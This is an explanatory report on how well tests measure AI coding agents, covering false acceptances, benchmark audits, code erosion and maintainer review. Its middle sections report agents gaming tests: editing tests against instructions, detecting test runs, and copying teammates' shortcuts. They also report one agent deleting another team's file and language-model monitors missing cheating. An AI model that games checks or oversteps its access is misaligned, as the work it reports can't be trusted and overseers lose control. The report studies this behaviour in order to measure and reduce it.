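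They then used a language model to write tests that pass with the reference fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Together, the two checks suggest that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that the tools' resolve rates were about six percentage points too high.

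One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The library sometimes gave an error about imaginary coordinates when there weren't any. The reference fix corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check in the situation described in the bug report, which stopped the false error but also let through coordinates that were actually imaginary. The patch passed because the benchmark's tests didn't include any such coordinates.

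Yu and colleagues searched harder for mistakes, with a system that used GPT-5 to write tests for code affected by the fix, then to write deliberately faulty patches that still passed. The system added a new test for each faulty patch that got through. Of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A test can run a line of code without checking that its result is right, and tests that simply ran more of the relevant code exposed wrong patches in only eight more tasks than the system's initial tests. The tests added in response to the faulty patches exposed wrong patches in another 53 tasks.

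The 19.8% rejection rate depends on what counts as wrong. The Django bug report didn't mention passwords that aren't text, so someone could reasonably call the missing conversion a gap in the specification rather than a bug. Yu and colleagues corrected their new tests for 53 tasks after finding that the tests required details specific to the reference fix. Excluding those tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

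*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier effort, rejected 28.4% of 599 passing patches for SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% of 584 for SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues ran its added tests on their larger collection of patches, the tests rejected only about 1%. The earlier percentages may come from a selection of tasks with weak tests, and they are a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole.

These figures give the share of accepted patches that are wrong, but we can also use them to roughly estimate *f*, the share of wrong patches that pass. For the top agent in Yu's study, 62.2% of tasks had a right patch and 16.6% had a wrong one that passed. If the patches that failed the tests were all wrong too, 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and 44% of those passed the original tests. The same calculation with Wang's averages gives about 13%. The 10% assumed in the earlier table is therefore optimistic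 for this benchmark. Part of the gap between 13% and 44% comes from Yu's stricter standard, and part may come from differences between the agents, since a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct code, which the formula above does not account for. If they reject a share *g* of correct attempts, the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *g*), while the chance of a false acceptance stays the same. With *p* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 87% to 77%.

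OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

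In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description didn't mention that name, so a correct fix that used another name failed before any test could run. The tests for a SymPy task covered all three bugs fixed in the original pull request, but the task description covered only one.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more flaws. This selection also made the audit likely to find correct patches that the tests rejected, but unlikely to find wrong patches that they accepted.

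Some models passed these tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a remembered detail, that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter the tests required. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or fixes from memory. This makes it harder to interpret the 95.1% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored on a large set of Verified tasks in Liu and Han's harness comparison. Unless that set left out the flawed tasks, the model must have passed most of them by either remembering or guessing the required details.

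OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken, while human engineers found 249. Based on these reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

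In the agent review, 4.1% of all tasks had as their main flaw tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Yu and colleagues also tested 150 Pro tasks, and their strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's reviewers assigned each task its main flaw, while Yu's system kept searching for gaps in the tests until it found one.

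False acceptances raise a benchmark score and false rejections lower it, so the overall score can look reasonable even when many individual verdicts are wrong. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark as flawed.

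### Why a visible test invites shortcuts

The wrong patches described so far could all be honest mistakes. Test gaming means making tests pass with a shortcut that does not do what the task asked. Researchers often call this reward hacking, a broader term for scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose.

A function that stored the expected answers for 25 and 20 items would pass both tests in the page-count example. If the model can see the tests, it can look for any program that passes, and on a hard task such a shortcut may be much easier to find than a real solution. Each failure message then gives it more information about what will pass. Training can make models more likely to take these shortcuts, because developers often reward models for passing automated tests.

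MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while mentioning instructions not to cheat. This behaviour is difficult to measure because the test result alone doesn't distinguish an honest solution from a shortcut.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this difficulty by making the tests contradict the specification. Any pass is then a shortcut, and the ideal score is zero. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways:

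| Version | Change to the tests |
|---|---|
| One-off | One test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when the specification implies 2 |
| Conflicting | The original test stays, and another demands a different answer for the same input |

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the reference fix or the unchanged code could pass. The agents could read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty.

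GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Shortcuts were less common on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

In the one-off version, an agent that follows the test may be making a sensible guess about what the maintainers want, because a test in a real project is often more precise than the bug report, as OpenAI's audits showed. That explanation doesn't fit the conflicting version, because no ordinary function should return two different results for the same input. The 54% is therefore better evidence of test gaming than the 76%. Neither figure estimates how often these models cheat when an honest solution exists, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

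Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite the instructions. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of shortcuts, including code that detected when a test was running.

Zhong and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to find cheating in records of the runs. The two models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case that Opus 4 missed, an agent had described the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting unambiguous cases, and that additional hidden tests helped only slightly. They also used LiveCodeBench problems, so their result is consistent with the higher detection rates on short problems but provides little evidence about large repositories.

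### Instructions, test access and permission to stop

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the short problems. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop if the tests were faulty. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original problems didn't change significantly. Instructions mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

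Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their performance and kept them from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. The agents could still write code that handled the tested cases differently from other inputs.

Another change let agents end the run and ask for a person's help by submitting a set phrase. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. An agent that must keep submitting until the tests pass can finish an impossible task only by cheating, so a harness that lets it report that the tests are wrong removes part of the pressure to cheat.

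The feedback loop increased cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Some of that three-point gain may also come from shortcuts, because agents could see the original tests too and the researchers found cheating among the passing runs.

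*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with built-in opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple measures to secure the environment lowered the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points (a relative drop of 87.7%) without reducing the share of tasks completed. In 72% of the cases with shortcuts, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning.

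The two benchmarks give different results on whether harder tasks lead to more cheating. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The difference may come from how the tasks are designed. Making Thaman's tasks harder makes the honest solution less attractive. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, and an agent may need to understand a complicated repository before it can find a shortcut.

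An agent can also pass the tests by looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluation didn't intend to provide, such as a project's later history on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI deletes that history and also blocks network access.

### Shortcuts by current models

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table shows some of the 20 models.

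| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the models at the top and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

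Besides test gaming, the benchmark counts cases where an agent crosses a boundary to reach its goal. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The percentages therefore don't directly measure the rate of false acceptances in coding. They also can't show whether models have improved since ImpossibleBench, which gave agents tasks with no honest way to pass.

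*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers another way to measure cheating on tasks that can be solved honestly. The benchmark plants a known shortcut in each coding or command-line task, so software can detect when an agent takes it.

Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and labels 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and the number of uneventful runs is unknown, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The reports also leave out any shortcuts that users didn't notice.

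A low cheating rate in one setting may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Many coding loops also stop once the work passes the visible tests.

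Seeing another agent cheat had a larger effect. After a teammate's shortcut had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the shortcut, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So when agents work in parallel and share a record of their attempts, those attempts aren't independent, and one accepted shortcut can spread to many later attempts.

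## What happens to code that is edited many times

A patch that passes its tests becomes the starting point for the next change. The agent making that change reads the existing code, including any mistakes the tests missed, and often has no record of why the code was written that way.

Suppose the website from the page-count example later needs an export feature. A new session of the agent writes it without opening `pages.py` and works out the number of pages itself:

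```python
# pages.py
def page_count(n, size):
    return (n + size - 1) // size

# export.py, from a later session
total_pages = (len(items) + 9) // 10
```

The two formulas agree, so nothing fails. Then the user asks for an advert at the top of every page, which leaves room for nine results instead of ten. A third session changes the website's page size to nine, and the tests for `page_count` pass. But the export still divides by ten, so with 20 items the website has three pages and the export reports two.

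Functions tend to grow over many edits because the smallest change that makes a failing test pass is often one more `if` in the function that failed. Each addition is reasonable by itself, but after ten of them the function is hard to change safely.

The user may also have said in an early session that the export must always match the website. Unless somebody put that requirement into a test, a comment or a project file, it won't be available to the tool in a later session. It can also be lost within one long session if compaction leaves it out of the summary.

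Even a small risk adds up over many changes. If each later change has a 5% chance of breaking a particular requirement without anyone noticing, there is a 36% chance that the software still meets that requirement after 20 changes. At 1% per change, the chance is 82%.

### Extending the same program in stages

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent writes a program to meet the first checkpoint's specification, then extends its own code to meet each later one. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

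At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and its existing files, but none of the earlier conversation. The benchmark therefore can't separate the effects of lost context from those of repeated editing. The agent never sees the grading tests.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the study. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but all the new and earlier tests at only 14.8%. So at almost half of the checkpoints where the new work was fully correct, the agent had either broken something from an earlier checkpoint or never gotten it right. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

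The core tests cover behaviour stated in the specification. Averaged over the models, the share of checkpoints where the code passed these tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this may be because later specifications are harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't check this by having agents attempt the late checkpoints from clean code.

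*Beyond Isolated Tasks* describes a benchmark of 963 pull requests in 168 chains from six Python projects. Testing each change in isolation overstated coding agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points, because it left out the effects of their earlier mistakes.

### Measuring the clutter

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself, in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by about one with each `if` or loop. Each function gets a weight:

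```
weight  = complexity * sqrt(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 36 lines, and four with complexity 3 and 9 lines each. The large function weighs 72 and the small ones weigh 9 each, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into three simple ones would reduce erosion to zero, even though the program would still make most of the same decisions.

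Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

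For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Among the human projects, erosion varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 for hobby projects and 0.37 for the most popular ones. Erosion increased over time in 53% of the human projects, so deterioration is common without agents too. The agents' scores rose five to seven times as fast per step, but that ratio is unreliable because a step was a whole new specification for the agents and a sampled commit for the human projects.

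The table combines the study's results with newer ones from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*.

| Code | Passed all tests so far | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid clutter | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
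| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

An instruction to avoid clutter brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average, so models don't have to write cluttered code. But GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at fewer checkpoints. In most cases, the instruction made the agent's code cleaner at the start, but the code still got worse later. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code got cleaner from the first checkpoint to the last.

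Cleaner code and correct code evidently aren't closely linked on this benchmark. The newest models write less redundant code, but their correctness has hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average, although the leaderboard's breakdown of that score doesn't add up. It passed all the tests at only three more checkpoints out of 196 than GPT-5.5. With more effort, Opus 5.5 produced much cleaner code but passed slightly fewer checkpoints, at four times the cost.

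### Repeated requests to improve secure code

Agents in SlopCodeBench had a new specification to meet at each step, but a model asked only to improve working code has less to guide it. For *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed took ten short C and Java programs in which security tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, each time starting from its previous version. They ran each program through four such chains with different kinds of request, which produced 400 versions.

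| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The code had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one chain, GPT-4o sped up a memory function by removing the check that kept it within its allotted space. By round seven it had written its own memory manager, which could use memory after releasing it. In another chain, it responded to a vague request to improve a database function by removing the protection against malicious input in round two, and later rounds built on the unprotected version.

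Even requests for better security often made the code less secure. Only 27% of the rounds with such requests reduced the risk overall, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds tended to add layers of encryption and checking that didn't fit together properly.

The experiment could hardly have shown an improvement, because the programs started with no known vulnerabilities. This also makes the paper's figure of a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds hard to interpret. GPT-4o worked without tests, scanner results or a reviewer, and it is now an old model. The results are a reason for caution about open-ended requests for improvement, but they don't show that each pass of an ordinary coding loop makes code less secure.

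Later models have the problem too. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that security declined over repeated refinement in all three models tested, including GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, in both Java and Python. The measured decline depended heavily on the method. Automatic scanners gave rates between 4.2% and 10.5%, while a language model reviewing the code gave rates of 42.5% and 46.9% for those two models. Scanners miss faults in logic and language models raise false alarms, so the true rates could lie in between.

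### Whether earlier fixes survive a conversation

Users often add requirements as they go, and a change made for a later request can undo an earlier fix. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) tested this with 11 tasks, most from SWE-bench. The agent, OpenCode with Gemini 2.5 Flash (a small model from 2025), either received the full bug report at once or conversed with a language model that played one of three kinds of user.

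| How the agent got the task | Resolved, out of 11 | Broke a test that had passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report at once | 3 | 2 |
| User who makes precise corrections | 4 | 5 |
| User who changes their mind | 4 | 4 |
| User who gives vague requests | 3 | 5 |

In one conversation about the astronomy library Astropy, the agent's first edit was the same one-line change as the reference fix. The simulated user then asked vaguely whether it would work for every combination of inputs. The agent restructured the surrounding functions and broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before. It couldn't discover this because a problem with its environment kept it from running the tests.

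That case shows how a correct fix can be lost, but not how often this happens. With 11 tasks, the difference between two and five runs with regressions could easily be due to chance.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is larger and uses current models. Eleven agents worked on 72 tasks in conversation with a simulated user, and the harness ran all the tests after every turn. In 22 of the tasks, the user brought up a second bug only after the agent had fixed the first. An agent resolved one of these tasks only if its code passed the tests for both bugs and for existing behaviour.

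GPT-6 Astra had resolved 12.5% of the tasks after one turn and 81.9% after eight. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 80.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 31.9% to 76.4%. So most sessions with these models ended with all the old and new requirements met. The steep rise is limited evidence of the models' ability to correct themselves, because the user revealed more information at each turn and no agent could finish the 22 two-bug tasks in one turn.

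Wu and colleagues don't report how often a later turn broke an earlier fix. Their sessions also end as soon as all the tests pass, so the results can't show how further requests would have affected code that was already correct. In the single-task runs that Cim and colleagues studied, agents that kept working after producing a correct patch seldom broke it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

In real projects, reviewers and maintainers can clean up code between changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for lasting effects in 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study identified adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users can add to a repository.

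The comparison group was 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and were similar in age, community size and recent activity. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed. If warnings rose from 100 to 140 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 110 in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 30 extra warnings.

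| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +2.6%, not significant |
| Warnings from a code analyser | +30.3% |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |

The average for lines added doesn't show how brief the increase was. Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but that gain had disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

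More code brings more warnings, whoever writes it. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth in a separate analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Most of the increase in warnings and complexity therefore came from the larger amount of code, and only a small part came from code that was more complicated for its size.

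The researchers also found that complexity and warnings slowed later work. They estimate that complexity would have had to rise about fourfold to cancel the gain in output, so this slowdown can't fully explain why output returned to normal. They think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, output, warnings and complexity all stayed elevated.

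A configuration file shows only that somebody tried the tool, and the comparison projects may have used other AI assistants. The data end in August 2025, and both models and tools have changed greatly since then. The study is still good evidence that extra code produced out of enthusiasm for a tool can need maintenance after that enthusiasm fades.

### Whether messy code hampers later agents

Complexity measures reflect what people find hard to read, and agents may cope with complex code better than people do. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested whether cleaner code helps agents, using six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behaviour, but one had far more warnings from the code analyser SonarQube. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total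 of 660 runs.

The agent's code passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones, so cleanliness made no measurable difference to correctness. On clean code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The saving came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on clean code. It read 1.8% more on tasks centred on one very complicated function. Splitting such a function into smaller ones helps if the agent can find the right one by searching for its name. In the Commons BCEL library, splitting cut the tokens read on one task by 35%. In another project, Genie, the cleanup only added functions around the complicated part, and the agent read 8% more tokens on one task.

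Results varied widely, and the clean version was cheaper on only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to reveal a difference. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser and has an interest in showing that clean code helps, so their finding that correctness didn't change is more credible.

These results don't show that clutter is harmless to agents. Pass rates were above 90%, so the tasks may have been too easy to show an effect. The two versions in each pair also shared a sound architecture that developers had built over years, and each task was a single change. A poor early design decision of the kind SlopCodeBench tests for would be the same in both versions.

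### Runs that last for days

In an unattended run of several days, a harness can rely on compaction, or it can start new sessions and keep everything important in files. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a large project at Anthropic in early 2026 that used the second approach. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy followed roughly this cycle:

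```
repeat forever:
    start a fresh session in a new container, with the same instructions
    read the progress notes and choose a task
    create a file naming the task, so that no other agent takes it
    change and test a private copy of the code
    merge in the other agents' changes, then share the result
    delete the task file
```

No agent was in charge of the others. Their shared memory was the repository, which held the code, the commit history, lists of failed approaches, and progress notes that the agents were instructed to update often. A new session could continue the work from these files without the earlier conversation, but any decision that hadn't been written down was lost.

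The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of almost $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

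The code deteriorated in the same ways as in the experiments. Agents often wrote new versions of functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to improve the overall design. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. To prevent this, Carlini added an automatic check that rejected changes to the shared code if they broke existing tests.

The check protected what already worked but didn't make the remaining work easier. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing functions. The compiler's programs ran slower than those produced by GCC, a standard compiler, with all its optimisations turned off. The compiler also still had to call GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.

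Much of the human work went into the tests. When the agents first tried to build Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random selection, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Few software projects have a trusted program like GCC to compare against. The project was also a single run without a control, so it can't show how much the fresh sessions, the notes or the specialised agents contributed.

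### Using further rounds to clean up

Agents can also remove some of the clutter. To build three of their six pairs, Trivedi and Schmitt had agents clean up messy open-source projects. The agents worked through SonarQube's warnings one module at a time and ran the tests after each one.

| Project | Warnings before | Warnings after | Complexity per 1,000 lines before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
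| Commons BCEL | 2,711 | 694 | 108.3 | 102.8 |
| Genie | 1,262 | 152 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| CKAN | 3,632 | 1,006 | 76.5 | 69.3 |

The agents removed 72% to 88% of the warnings without breaking the tests. Unlike GPT-4o in the security experiment, they had a specific list of faults to fix and a way to check that the program still worked. Complexity fell by only 5% to 9%, because much of the work was tidying, such as deleting unused code and replacing repeated text. The agents split up some very large functions, but that mostly moves complexity elsewhere in the code, and they left a few of the largest structures unchanged.

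For the other three pairs, the researchers had agents make clean projects messy, again using the tests as a safeguard. One project went from 94 warnings to 2,825 and still passed its tests. Tests can keep a cleanup from changing what the program does, but they won't stop clutter from coming back, so a loop meant to keep code clean needs a separate check for clutter.

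## How much of the output is merged and released

Tests don't keep clutter out of a project, so many shared projects rely on a maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes. A patch that passes the tests does what the tests cover, but it becomes part of the project only when a maintainer merges it. It helps other people only when they use a release, a published version they can install, that includes it. A coding tool's measured benefit depends heavily on whether a study counts patches that pass tests, are merged, are released or are used.

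A maintainer might send back the correct page-count fix because the project already has a function for rounding up, or because the export feature still contains the same mistake. After a merge, visitors to the website still can't see their last five results until the owner puts the new version online.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported how often maintainers would merge patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

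The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the ones they rejected were close. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this 68% baseline.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge them on 25%, a gap of 35 points. The study's adjustment divides the 25% by 0.68, which gives 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. The study's actual average gap was similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

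The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the adjusted gap would be 14 points at the low end of the interval and 29 at the high end, so a gap remains in both cases but its size is uncertain.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two kinds of rejection are mostly further cases of tests accepting wrong patches. Patch quality varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

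METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their patches after review. Human developers usually can, and the 47 human patches were the finished versions that projects had accepted, so the study doesn't compare agents with people on equal terms. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

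The review conditions also differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model of each period.

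### Scoring a patch by maintainers' criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, applies maintainers' standards to newer models. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover more than hidden tests can:

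| What the grader examines | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the patch |
| Damage to existing code | The project's build and checks must succeed |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the patch may change |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written standard |

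Each criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, or a sign of quality that affects only the score. The score of one attempt is

```
0                                  if the patch fails any blocker
weighted share of criteria it met  otherwise
```

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so the average score is never higher than the share of patches that clear every blocker, and it is usually lower. For example, if one patch clears every blocker and meets 80% of the weighted criteria, and another fails one blocker, their average score is 40%, although half of them are mergeable.

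A patch can fail a blocker even if the program behaves correctly. One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same on screen, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place.

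Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in `page_count`, an agent that corrects it but leaves the same wrong formula in the export feature would fail a thoroughness criterion.

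| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
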